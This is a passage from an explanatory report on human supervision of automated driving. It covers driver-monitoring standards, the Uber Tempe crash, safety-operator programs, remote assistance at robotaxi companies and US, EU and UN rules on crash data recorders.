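In the United States, the NTSB asked NHTSA and SAE International in 2020 to develop performance standards for monitoring. SAE International showed little interest. NHTSA told the NTSB in 2025 that it could develop standards by itself, and it presented early research that November. In letters sent in April 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to require all new Level 2 cars to have monitoring that can warn drivers when short glances away from the road add up, distinguish a look at the road from a look at an object between the driver and the road, and time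 its alerts to minimize how long the driver looks away. It asked Ford to make the same changes in its new vehicles. The NTSB cannot compel NHTSA or Ford to act.

### Whether monitoring changes what drivers do

Warnings change behavior in the short term. In the Volvo experiments, drivers who received reminders watched the road more than those who did not, but the groups also received different instructions, so the reminders may not account for the whole difference.

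Over longer periods, drivers adapt to whatever the system measures. For about a month, IIHS researchers followed 14 people who drove a Tesla with Autopilot, which used a torque-based system to monitor drivers. The NTSB notes that they received a first warning for having their hands off the wheel every 3.2 miles on average, or about every three minutes at 65 mph. Warnings escalated far less often in the last week than in the first because the drivers had learned to respond sooner.

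This shows that drivers learned what response the system required and when, but a carmaker that looked only at its warning data could mistake it for an improvement in attention. A driver who touches the wheel at each reminder and then returns to her phone produces the same warning data as one who has started to watch the road. Researchers need video of what drivers do between warnings, or a staged hazard, to tell them apart.

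A system's design can also keep drivers engaged without warnings. The NTSB cites research on shared steering control, which keeps the car less precisely centered in its lane but keeps drivers more engaged, partly because they can feel that the steering is imperfect. Only systems that require hands on the wheel can offer this benefit, and carmakers have been moving toward hands-free driving.

### Tesla's 2023 recall and the sleeping drivers

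The largest attempt to fix weak monitoring began in December 2023, when Tesla recalled about 2 million cars, nearly all it had on US roads. NHTSA had concluded that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The recall's software update made the alerts more prominent and added more checks on whether drivers were paying attention.

In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because cars that had received it were still crashing. The agency was also concerned that part of the remedy required owners to opt in and that drivers could easily reverse it. Even a good remedy would prevent only some crashes, so crashes after the recall do not show that it had no effect. To measure the effect, NHTSA would need to compare crash rates per mile with Autopilot on before and after the update.

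In September 2026, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois asked the US government to act on misuse of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, as Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports. He cited an NBC News investigation that found 43 videos of people who appeared to be asleep in the driver's seat of a moving Tesla, 17 of them from 2026. He also asked whether NHTSA had evaluated how well Tesla's safeguards work when the cabin camera has a poor view of the driver. Tesla says both systems require a "fully attentive" driver with hands on the wheel, but many owners say they can take their hands off for long periods.

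Forty-three videos cannot show how common it is for drivers to sleep at the wheel. People film unusual things, some of the drivers may have been pretending, and the number of videos would rise with the number of Teslas even if drivers behaved the same. But if even a few of the videos are genuine, the monitoring in those cars failed to detect closed eyes, which are easier to recognize than a wandering mind. Euro NCAP expects a car to identify sleep after 3 seconds.

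### The case against frequent warnings

Carmakers have good reasons not to warn drivers every time they look away from the road. Some glances, such as a look in the mirror before changing lanes, are part of driving. For these glances, Euro NCAP gives points only if the car makes its collision warning or lane support more sensitive while the driver is looking away, and none for warning the driver about the glance.

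False alarms are a bigger problem, because attentive driving is much more common than distraction. Suppose a system checks the driver every 5 seconds, or 720 times an hour, and she is distracted in 1% of those checks. If it catches 95% of the distractions and wrongly flags 2% of the attentive moments, it will give about 7 correct warnings an hour and 14 false ones. A driver who finds that two warnings in three are wrong will start to ignore them, including the correct ones. She may also turn the monitoring off where the car allows it, or stop using the automation, which reduces safety only if the automation was making her safer.

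Euro NCAP has accepted part of this argument. Its test drivers note irrelevant warnings while driving on public roads, and it can withhold points for monitoring that causes serious acceptance problems. In ordinary driving, a carmaker may suppress further distraction warnings for the rest of the trip once the driver has acknowledged one, as long as the car also responds in other ways.

One such response is to trigger the collision warning or emergency braking at least 0.2 seconds earlier when the driver is looking away. This doesn't annoy drivers, because it happens only when there is a hazard. But at 70 mph a car travels only about 6 meters in 0.2 seconds, and it still has to detect the obstacle, which the Ford in Philadelphia did far too late. Where the automation has a known blind spot like this one, the carmaker cannot use the earlier response as a reason to warn the driver less.

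The argument is strongest against warnings that are triggered too easily, and it hardly applies to the San Antonio driver. He had looked away twice in half a minute, for at least 5 seconds each time, and was spending four-fifths of his time looking at a screen. A system that added up his glances away from the road could have given no warnings during hours of normal driving, and a forceful warning to look at the road would still have been justified in his case.

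## Employing people to supervise: test drivers and remote staff

A company that employs people to supervise automated driving has more control over them than a carmaker has over its customers. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), on the Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, is the fullest account of an employer that made little use of that control.

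### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a Volvo XC90 with Uber's experimental driving system was traveling at about 44 mph on a lit city road. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car's radar detected her from about 107 meters away, 5.6 seconds before impact, but the system never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
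|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

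Each time the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not detect that the woman was moving steadily across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lanes. It did not assume that pedestrians would cross outside a crosswalk, although it could predict a crossing if it tracked someone consistently as a pedestrian.

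The system recognized an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and held back the brakes for one second. Uber had built in this delay, which it called "action suppression", because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. Afterwards, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent a collision. Hard braking no longer could, so 0.2 seconds before impact the car sounded an alert and began a plan to slow gently. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit and killed the woman at 39 mph.

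Removing the delay alone would not have helped much, because the software also limited how quickly braking could build up. Braking needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum of 7 meters per second squared. By a rough calculation, braking immediately within those limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 to about 35 mph, or to about 23 mph with the faster build-up that Uber adopted after the crash.

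The Volvo also had collision warning and emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. Uber turned both off whenever its own system was driving, because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not prioritize competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, restaged the crash with a dummy, a standard XC90 also avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

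### The operator and her employer

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down toward the phone, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it.

According to the NTSB, an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend before the crash site. This limit seems too strict because it appears to subtract the full time the car needs to stop, even though a car covers less ground while braking than at full speed. The car was 74 meters from the crash site when it left the bend and needed about 22 meters to stop, which left the driver about 2.6 seconds to react.

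Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat ready to drive, and the other used a laptop to record unusual events. Uber then gave the driver a tablet for recording events and removed the second person, which allowed it to run more cars.

A camera filmed the cabin, but managers rarely watched the video, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. Uber fired nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times with the automation on, and Uber had given her an award for her performance.

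### Why the NTSB put the operator first

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

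This ordering seems to reflect how directly each factor led to the crash. Uber's design relied on the operator to act in this kind of emergency, and the NTSB concluded that she would probably have had time to avoid the woman or slow down if she had been attentive.

But the same reasoning applies to other factors, such as Volvo's emergency braking, which would probably have prevented the crash if it had been on. The NTSB also called the operator's prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and found that Uber's safety culture had contributed to it. If a lapse is typical of the job, an employer should expect it from the next person hired, so the design of the job matters more for preventing another crash than one operator's failure does.

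However, complacency does not fully explain what she did. She put the phone in place before the car left the garage, and the show was streaming before she reached a public road. Complacency about an automated system does not usually involve watching television. Prosecutors in Arizona later charged her and not Uber, while the NTSB addressed all six of its recommendations to organizations.

### Building a supervision program

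The crash suggests seven parts of a program for safety operators. Uber changed all of them before it resumed testing in December 2018.

| Part of the program | Uber before the crash | Uber after the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Check of driving record; drug tests only sporadic | Regular drug tests, before hiring and at random |
| Training | Three weeks, including practice with dummy pedestrians | More on distraction and on the limits of the automation; yearly recertification |
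| Hours | Up to 10 hours of driving, with a break after 4.5 | 4 hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a break after 2 |
| Second operator | None since autumn 2017 | One in every car |
| Cabin video | Infrequent checks | A chime when the driver looks away for several seconds, and a report to the supervisor |
| Reporting | Encouragement to report rule-breaking | A channel for any employee's safety concerns |
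| Authority to stop testing | Head of operations doubled as safety manager | Independent safety department; any employee can request a halt |

The crash offers little support for relying on selection or training. The operator met Uber's standard for driving records, and her training had covered jaywalking pedestrians. The NTSB ruled out her driving experience and knowledge of the system as factors. Training on known failures may still help an operator who is watching the road. She should have learned in training that the car might fail to recognize a jaywalker and could hold back its brakes without alerting her.

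Limits on hours would not have prevented this crash either, because she had been on public roads for only 39 minutes and investigators found no evidence of fatigue. Limits protect against tiredness, but in the vigilance experiments most of the decline came within the first half hour, and Uber's limit is two hours. Having two operators swap seats every half hour would fit that evidence better.

The case for a second operator is stronger, although nobody has measured the benefit in a controlled trial. Suppose that each person misses one hazard in ten. If their lapses are independent, both will miss one in 100. But if the second person misses half of the hazards that the driver misses, both will miss one in 20. A second person without a brake pedal can do little more than shout a warning, which takes time.

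For tests at speeds above 25 mph, Pennsylvania's guidance, which the Tempe crash influenced, calls for either a second operator or extra training for a lone operator. By late 2019, every company testing in Pennsylvania used two operators. Arizona had not added such a requirement for test cars with a person inside.

Evidence from the crash best supports reviewing cabin video. The operator looked down 23 times in the nearly three minutes before the impact, so a short extract from that trip would have exposed the problem. Managers can review a sample rather than everything. If an operator uses a phone on one trip in five, checking ten random trips has an 89% chance of catching it at least once. The checks must be random rather than prompted by reports, because colleagues may not report violations, and nobody had reported this operator.

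Near misses can reveal a fault before it causes a death. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators said they routinely encountered jaywalkers, so the company's data probably contained other cases in which the software failed to recognize one. An operator may not notice a wrong classification if the pedestrian gets out of the way in time, so engineers need to search the system's logs as well as collect operators' reports.

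Someone must be able to act on the reports. At Uber, the person in charge of running the test cars was also responsible for their safety and had no experience in safety management. The argument for separating the two roles is based on this conflict of interest, not on any measured reduction in crashes.

Uber also changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it, allow for jaywalkers and brake in an emergency without delay. Volvo's safety systems stayed on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a car running software from September 2018 started to brake more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the woman. Testing resumed on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph.

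### Tesla's in-car monitors

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat of each car. These monitors could tell the car to stop, but they had no steering wheel or pedals in front of them, so they could do less than Uber's operator could have done in an emergency that required steering.

Tesla has reported to NHTSA crashes that happened with monitors aboard. Those crashes reflect how the car and the monitor performed together, so they cannot show how safe the car would be without a monitor aboard. To show that, Tesla would also have to publish how often monitors stepped in and what would probably have happened if they had not.

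### Remote assistance and remote driving

Much of the public information about remote staff comes from an inquiry by Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts. In February 2026 he sent questions to seven companies, and all of them replied, including Aurora (2026), which develops driverless trucks. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) summarizes the replies and adds details from later correspondence.

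| Company | Can remote staff drive the car? | Location of staff | Typical one-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | No, but some can prompt a stopped car to move at 2 mph | US and the Philippines | 150 milliseconds from the US, 250 from abroad |
| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 mph, as a last resort | US | Not disclosed |
| Zoox | No | US | Not disclosed; 333 milliseconds at worst |
| May Mobility | No | US | 100 to 140 milliseconds; 500 at worst |
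| Motional | No | US | 300 milliseconds from car to agent, 80 back |
| Nuro | No | US | 200 milliseconds |
| Aurora | No | US | Not disclosed |

Tesla is the only one of the seven companies that permits remote driving. Its staff can take control once a car has slowed to 2 mph or less, for example to move it out of a dangerous position. Waymo has a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to creep forward at a fixed steering angle to get off a high-speed road. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

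Delay matters most for remote driving. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 10 mph, a car travels about 1.3 meters in that time. The office also notes that nobody has established a limit on delay for remote assistance. Tesla gave no figure for its delay, although delay matters more for Tesla than for the other companies.

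For remote assistance, the time an agent takes to answer matters more than transmission delay. Waymo says the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds", but the traffic around a stopped car can change completely in that time.

Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. Any available agent with the right certification can respond to a query from a car.

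All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars ask for help, but Waymo's staffing and trip figures set an upper limit on how much help its cars get. Seventy agents working around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, which is less than two minutes for each of the 400,000 weekly trips, even if the agents are never idle. This is far too little for continuous supervision but enough for several short exchanges on every trip.

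What agents can see and hear also varies. Motional's agents get feeds from the exterior cameras and sensors but can't see or hear the cabin. Zoox's agents can see and hear what the driving system detects, and can see what it plans to do. A display of what the system detects omits anything it has missed, so agents also need the raw video.

Remote agents' working conditions vary by company. Aurora's agents work 12-hour shifts. May Mobility gives its agents a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, plus lunch, and Tesla's get two 15-minute breaks and lunch. Answering occasional questions is less monotonous than watching a road, so the limits for safety operators may not apply to remote agents, though an agent may still misread a scene at the end of a long night shift.

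### Waymo cars and stopped school buses

A remote assistant's mistake contributed to one of the incidents now under federal investigation. Texas officials said Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update their software, but the incidents continued.

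The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin on January 12, 2026. A bus was picking up children with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus, and the Waymo car sent a remote agent the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car passed, the agent, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. No crash occurred.

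The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. The car had stopped correctly, then drove on after the agent gave it a wrong answer. But the agent's error cannot fully explain the wider problem, since Waymo judged that the software needed a recall.

The incident also exposes a weakness in the companies' main assurance, which is that their cars reject unsafe advice. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist in the way, but it has much less basis for rejecting an answer it requested because its own software was uncertain.

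Markey's office asked whether the agent had a US driver's license and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. The agent was in Michigan, so overseas staffing does not explain the error, although about half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and hold local licenses. An ordinary delay of 150 milliseconds would not hide flashing lights. Investigators still have to establish what the agent could see.

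Waymo tests its agents with recordings of real events and checks samples of their work. It could also mix recorded school-bus scenes into agents' ordinary questions. If they answered about 300 of these without a mistake, Waymo could be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that agents get fewer than 1% wrong. Waymo could also require two agents to agree on questions like this one before the car moves, because a wrong "No" could kill a child and a needless wait lasts only a minute or so.

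Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the NTSB added a March 25 incident to its investigation. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, safety researcher Phil Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

Agents also help after crashes. When a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, an agent in Novi called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, according to the NTSB. The car had already braked by itself.

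### What Congress has asked for

Politicians from both parties have raised concerns about remote staff. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Representative Buddy Carter, a Republican, had also questioned the use of staff in the Philippines. Waymo replied that its agents advise the cars but do not drive them. Its letter to Markey said that overseas agents learn US road rules, and that an entirely US-based team handles collisions and other complex events. Waymo also cited a 2025 audit by the certification company TÜV SÜD, which found that Waymo's remote assistance followed the industry's own best practice.

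On March 31, 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he had asked NHTSA to investigate the companies' practices. He was also preparing a bill to set standards for agents' location and qualifications, delay, and reporting. Reporting may matter most, because the school-bus case shows that even a licensed, nearby agent with a fast connection could give a wrong answer. Regulators can calculate an error rate only if companies disclose how many questions their agents answer and how many they get wrong.

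## Deciding what the vehicle must record

After a crash, investigators need to know whether the person or the system was in control, what the system had detected, what it had prompted the person to do, what the person did, and when each of these things happened. In most cars, this evidence is spread across several recordings, some of which engineers designed for other purposes.

### EDRs, DSSADs, telematics and camera images

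The event data recorder (EDR) is usually a function of the module that fires the airbags. It holds the last few seconds of data in temporary memory and continuously overwrites them. If an impact passes a set threshold, or an airbag deploys, the EDR copies the data to permanent memory. It is meant to show how the car moved before and during a crash, so it records speed, pedal and seat belt use, and the change in speed on impact.

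A data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) mainly records whether the human or the automation was driving. The *DSSAD guidance document*, a UN text hosted on the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, calls for a time-stamped entry whenever the automation switches on or off, leaves its operating conditions or begins a fallback. The DSSAD also stores continuous data on the car's motion and sensors around the time of a collision. TRL, a British transport research organization, includes takeover requests, emergency maneuvers and severe system failures among the entries.

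Telematics and camera images can fill some of the gaps. The UN group working on DSSADs agreed to require images around a collision or similar event, according to an April 2026 correction to the draft rules (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

| Recording | Trigger | Length and sampling rate | Where the data is stored | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDR (US standard) | An impact above a threshold, or an airbag deployment | 5 seconds before the crash, 2 samples a second; under the new rule, 20 seconds at 10 a second | In the car | How fast the car was going and whether the driver braked |
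| DSSAD | A change in the automation's status, or a collision | One entry per change, plus continuous data around a collision | In the car or elsewhere | Who was in control, what the system asked for, and when |
| Telematics | The manufacturer decides | The manufacturer decides | On the manufacturer's servers | Mode and alerts, if the manufacturer collects them |
| Camera images (draft UN rules) | A collision or similar event | From 7 seconds before to 7 seconds after | With the DSSAD data | What was there to see, including objects the system missed |

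The length of a recording limits how much investigators can learn about the driver's supervision. The San Antonio driver received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. A recording of the last 5 seconds would miss both alerts, and a recording of the last 20 seconds would miss the first. A log of warnings can cover the whole trip because it needs only one short entry per warning.

The sampling rate matters for fast actions. A car at 70 mph travels about 16 meters between samples taken twice a second, and 3 meters between samples taken ten times a second. At the lower rate, a driver could tap and release the brake between two samples.

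Some crashes and near misses may not trigger an EDR. A two-ton car that hits a pedestrian at 40 mph loses little more than 1 mph, which may be below the threshold, and a near miss involves no impact. A July 2026 industry proposal, GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160*, lists triggers for collisions with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, and for automatic emergency braking. The braking trigger would preserve data from some near misses.

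### The US standard and its delay

US law sets a standard for event data recorders, 49 CFR Part 563, but does not require cars to have one. NHTSA estimated that 99.5% of passenger vehicles from the 2021 model year did. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) lengthened the required recording from 5 to 20 seconds and raised the sampling rate from 2 to 10 samples a second. NHTSA expects 20 seconds to cover most of what happens when a car crosses an intersection, including rolling through a stop sign or running a red light.

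Carmakers originally had until September 1, 2027 to comply. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), published in May, moved the start to September 1, 2028. In the first year, 25% of each manufacturer's EDR-equipped vehicles must comply, then 50%, then 75%, and all of them from September 1, 2031. Small manufacturers have until 2032, and companies that alter vehicles or build them in stages have until 2033.

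Manufacturers had asked for more time mainly because a longer recording may need larger capacitors and a new circuit board, so that the EDR can finish copying its data on reserve power after a crash cuts the main supply. Their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, warned that some companies might disable EDRs that they could not redesign in time. This would have been legal, because Part 563 applies only to cars that have an EDR. NHTSA cited the risk as a reason for the delay.

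Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety replied that the change needed little more than new software and a small amount of memory. NHTSA estimates the cost at $0.87 per car for software alone and $2.20 for a full hardware upgrade. Its annual totals imply production of about 15 million cars a year. At that rate, the delay allows up to 38 million cars to be built with the shorter recording and saves $36 million to $90 million in total. NHTSA could not quantify the lost safety benefit.

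For supervised automation, the standard's omissions matter more than the delay. Even the longer recording does not have to show whether any automation was on. It must include the position of either the accelerator pedal or the engine throttle, but cruise control also opens the throttle, so a throttle reading does not show whether the driver was pressing the pedal.

The standard also allows large timing errors. A sample labeled as one second before the crash may come from any moment between 1.1 seconds before impact and the impact, and a car at 70 mph covers 34 meters in that time. Sampling ten times a second will show the sequence of the driver's actions more clearly, but the tolerance has not changed. To determine whether the driver braked before or after an alert, an investigator may therefore need a second recording with a more accurate clock.

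### What the NTSB has asked for since 2017

The NTSB first asked for automation data in 2017, after the Williston crash. It recommended that the Department of Transportation define what vehicles should record about their automated controls, and that NHTSA apply that definition to new vehicles and make the data readily available to federal investigators. It also asked NHTSA to set a standard format for companies to report crashes and the miles driven with automation on.

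By 2020 neither agency had taken suitable action, and the NTSB classified their responses as unacceptable. The NTSB repeated the request when NHTSA proposed the longer EDR recording in 2022. In its fall 2024 agenda, NHTSA planned to seek comments on adding data about partial automation to Part 563, but dropped the plan in 2025.

In March 2026 the NTSB closed the old recommendations as unfulfilled and replaced them. Its letter to NHTSA the next month asks that every new Level 2 car record at least:

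- whether the system was available
- when it was engaged, and when it refused to engage
- alerts to the driver
- faults in emergency braking, collision warning, driver monitoring, lane-departure prevention, lane centering and the partial automation itself.

A separate recommendation asks for telematics that would notify the manufacturer of crashes it has to report.

The list would establish who was in control and what the car prompted the driver to do, but the NTSB's own findings would justify a longer one. The agency counts hazard detection among the critical information that investigators lack, yet the list omits what the system detected. It also omits where the driver was looking. A San Antonio recording that met this minimum could show that BlueCruise was on and that the driver got two alerts, but it would not show whether the car had detected the stopped Honda. The new wording also drops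 the 2017 demand that federal investigators have ready access to the data.

### Europe, the United Nations and China

The European Union has required EDRs in new types of passenger car since July 2022 and in all new passenger cars since July 2024. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/545* (2022) sets the technical rules. According to a Council of the EU paper, this regulation applies an amended version of UN Regulation 160, which covers the data elements, their format, overwriting and survival in a crash. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/2220* (2024) covers heavy vehicles.

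The European list includes more driver-assistance data than the American one. A EUDARTS Group paper on EDRs in Europe describes 23 elements that regulators added to the original set, including the status of emergency braking, adaptive cruise control and lane-departure warning. The NTSB argues that such data would in effect reveal Level 2 driving, though it would not distinguish BlueCruise's hands-free mode from its hands-required mode.

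The NTSB also says that European EDRs cover the 30 seconds before a crash, but 5 seconds is more likely for basic elements such as speed and braking. According to the EUDARTS Group, the US framework strongly influenced the original UN elements, and the US standard at the time specified 5 seconds at 2 samples a second. If the European figure is also 5 seconds, Europe is ahead of the United States in what EDRs record but not in how far back they go.

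A further revision of Regulation 160 is under discussion. A draft described by GlobalAutoRegs would raise the sampling rate to 10 times a second, record the accelerator pedal and throttle separately, and add the status of drowsiness and distraction warnings. It would apply to new vehicle types from September 2029 or 2031. The July industry proposal would log a Level 2 system's driver-monitoring warnings for the 240 seconds before a collision, which would have captured both San Antonio alerts. Documents that GlobalAutoRegs (2026) dates to August show that governments and industry still disagreed about sampling rates.

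For Level 3, EU law relies on UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems and requires a DSSAD. The global rules on automated driving systems approved in June 2026 are broader. They require data recording and take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). UN Regulation 185 is the version of these rules for countries whose authorities approve each model before sale. A parallel Global Technical Regulation is also open to countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars.

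Drafts of both versions included the 14 seconds of images. GlobalAutoRegs notes that the recording specifications changed again before adoption, so the final interval may differ.

China helped draft the Global Technical Regulation. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China's own standards will build on it with more detailed requirements for Levels 3 and 4. China has a separate national standard, GB 44497, for data storage in automated vehicles.

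The United States does not have to adopt the new rules. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each signatory is expected to start the process of adopting such a regulation, but can give written notice that it cannot do so. Even if the United States adopted the rules, they would not cover Level 2, because DSSAD rules apply only to systems that perform the whole driving task. US rules would therefore still not require the cars that depend most on human supervision to record whether the automation was on.

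### A model list of fields

A useful standard for Level 2 would go beyond the NTSB's minimum. In the list below, "log" means a time-stamped entry for every change during the trip. "Continuous" means ten samples a second for the last 30 seconds, which is long enough to include everything from the first San Antonio alert onward. "Images" means images covering a few seconds before and after a trigger.

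| Field | Question it settles | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Automation mode, and what caused each change | Who was in control, and did the driver or the system end the automation? | Log |
| Refusals to engage | Could the driver have believed the system was on when it was not? | Log |
| Software version | Which version was driving? | Log |
| Alerts requested and alerts actually given | What did the car ask the driver to do, and did the request reach her? | Log |
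| Faults, and safety features the driver had turned off | Was anything broken or disabled? | Log |
| Objects tracked, with type, distance and speed | Did the system detect the hazard? | Continuous |
| The object chosen as a reason to brake, if any | Did it detect the hazard but not respond? | Continuous |
| Braking and steering that the system requested, and what the car did | Did the system act, and did the brakes and steering follow? | Continuous |
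| Driver's pedals and force on the wheel, separate from the system's commands | What did the person do, and when? | Continuous |
| Direction of gaze, eye closure, and the system's confidence in both | Was the driver looking at the road? | Continuous |
| View of the road | Was the hazard visible, and did the system miss it? | Images |
| View of the driver | Was the gaze reading correct? | Images |
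| A shared clock, with a mark at the moment of impact | In what order did these things happen? | In every recording |

The alerts field records the request for an alert separately from whether the alert sounded, because a requested alert may not sound. In Philadelphia, Ford's system stored its request for a collision warning but not whether the car carried it out.

Driverless cars also need a log of every exchange with a remote assistant, including the question, the images the assistant saw, the answer and the time of each. In the Austin school-bus case, those entries would show whether the assistant had a clear view of the flashing lights before answering "No".

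Most of this data takes little memory. Sampling 100 values ten times a second for 30 seconds, at two bytes per value, produces about 60 kilobytes. Images need far more. Fourteen seconds of video at ten frames a second, with 100 kilobytes per frame, takes 14 megabytes for each camera. That much storage is cheap, but saving all the data is harder after a crash has cut the power, which is a good reason to write the log to permanent memory during the trip.

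### Privacy and access

Cabin images are the most intrusive item on the list, and the owner's consent may not cover a driver who has borrowed or rented the car. But if a carmaker stores only the software's estimate of where the driver was looking, nobody can check it. In the Philadelphia crash that estimate was "attentive", although the NTSB thinks the driver was probably using her phone. A reasonable compromise is to treat cabin images like EDR data, overwriting them continuously and saving a few seconds only when a crash triggers the recording.

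Under the US Driver Privacy Act of 2015, EDR data belongs to the car's owner or lessee. Others may read it only under listed exceptions, such as safety research that does not identify the person or the car. The Act refers to data retained by an EDR, so it may not protect cabin video or telematics data on a manufacturer's servers. Part 563 also does not limit how long a manufacturer keeps data it has received by telematics. Claims can arise months after a crash, which is a reason to keep crash data but does not justify keeping a record of every trip for years.

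Privacy received little attention when NHTSA consulted on the EDR delay. None of the seven commenters was a privacy organization. One anonymous person asked for clear limits on third parties' access, strong security and plain explanations of owners' rights. NHTSA replied that Part 563 does not require personally identifiable data, that EDRs overwrite their data unless a crash occurs, and that the 2015 Act already protects owners. That answer is adequate for speed and braking data, but NHTSA would need a different answer for a standard that included gaze or images.

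A June 2026 UN proposal, GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160* (2026), excludes from the scope of Regulation 160 the vehicle's identification number, its location, information about users, and the date and time of the event. This protects drivers by limiting what a recording reveals about them, but investigators need other evidence to show which crash the recording comes from.

DSSAD guidance makes a similar trade-off. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* says that the car's display should show when the automation switched on and off, but that access to the exact times should be restricted to comply with data protection law. A police officer at the roadside who cannot see the exact times may learn that the automation was on during the trip, but not whether it was on when the car crashed.

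Investigators also need tools to read the data. After the two BlueCruise crashes, neither the police nor the NTSB could have established that BlueCruise was on without help from Ford, which had to get a special tool from the supplier of its driver-monitoring system. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 160* (2021) would not have solved this problem, because it leaves retrieval tools and methods to national or regional rules. The DSSAD guidance is better because it calls for an electronic interface that follows a publicly available standard.

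An open interface makes tampering easier unless the data is protected. A vehicle-technology group within IEEE, an engineers' organization, warned NHTSA that outsiders could use a car's diagnostic port to copy or delete crash data. The group wants encrypted keys that give access only to the owner and to people with a legal exception. NHTSA declined to adopt the group's DSSAD standard because it was outside the scope of the EDR proposal. Any such scheme also needs a rule for who issues the keys. If only the manufacturer can unlock the data, thieves can't get at it, but a company that may be a defendant controls the evidence.

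Manufacturers are also concerned about access to recorded data. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) supported the Global Technical Regulation but told NHTSA that DSSAD data and the safety documents the regulation requires could create an "unprecedented legal burden" in US courts, where the other side can demand a company's records. It asked for trade secret protection and limits on using internal safety analyses as admissions. It also noted that biometric privacy laws in states such as Illinois and Texas could affect how companies collect and store gaze data.

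The request to protect internal analyses is reasonable up to a point, because engineers may stop writing frank memos if they fear a jury will see them. That does not justify withholding the crash recording itself, which documents what happened and may well help the manufacturer, for example by showing that the driver had switched the automation off. Legislators could address the concern about biometric laws by stating which gaze data a car may store, for how long, and who may retrieve it after a crash.

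## Reconstructing a crash from recorded data

Neither of the Fords that crashed with BlueCruise on in 2024 held a single recording that explained its crash. Investigators pieced the events together from several, which covered different periods and came from different parts of the car. The NTSB report on the two crashes suggests working in this order:

1. Preserve the car's power supply and electronic modules.
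2. List every source of data, including other vehicles, phones, nearby cameras and the manufacturer's servers.
3. Obtain the manufacturer's tools for reading the modules.
4. Put all the recordings on one clock.
5. Build a single timeline.
6. Check it against physical evidence, video and witnesses.
7. State what remains unknown, and why.

### Securing the recordings

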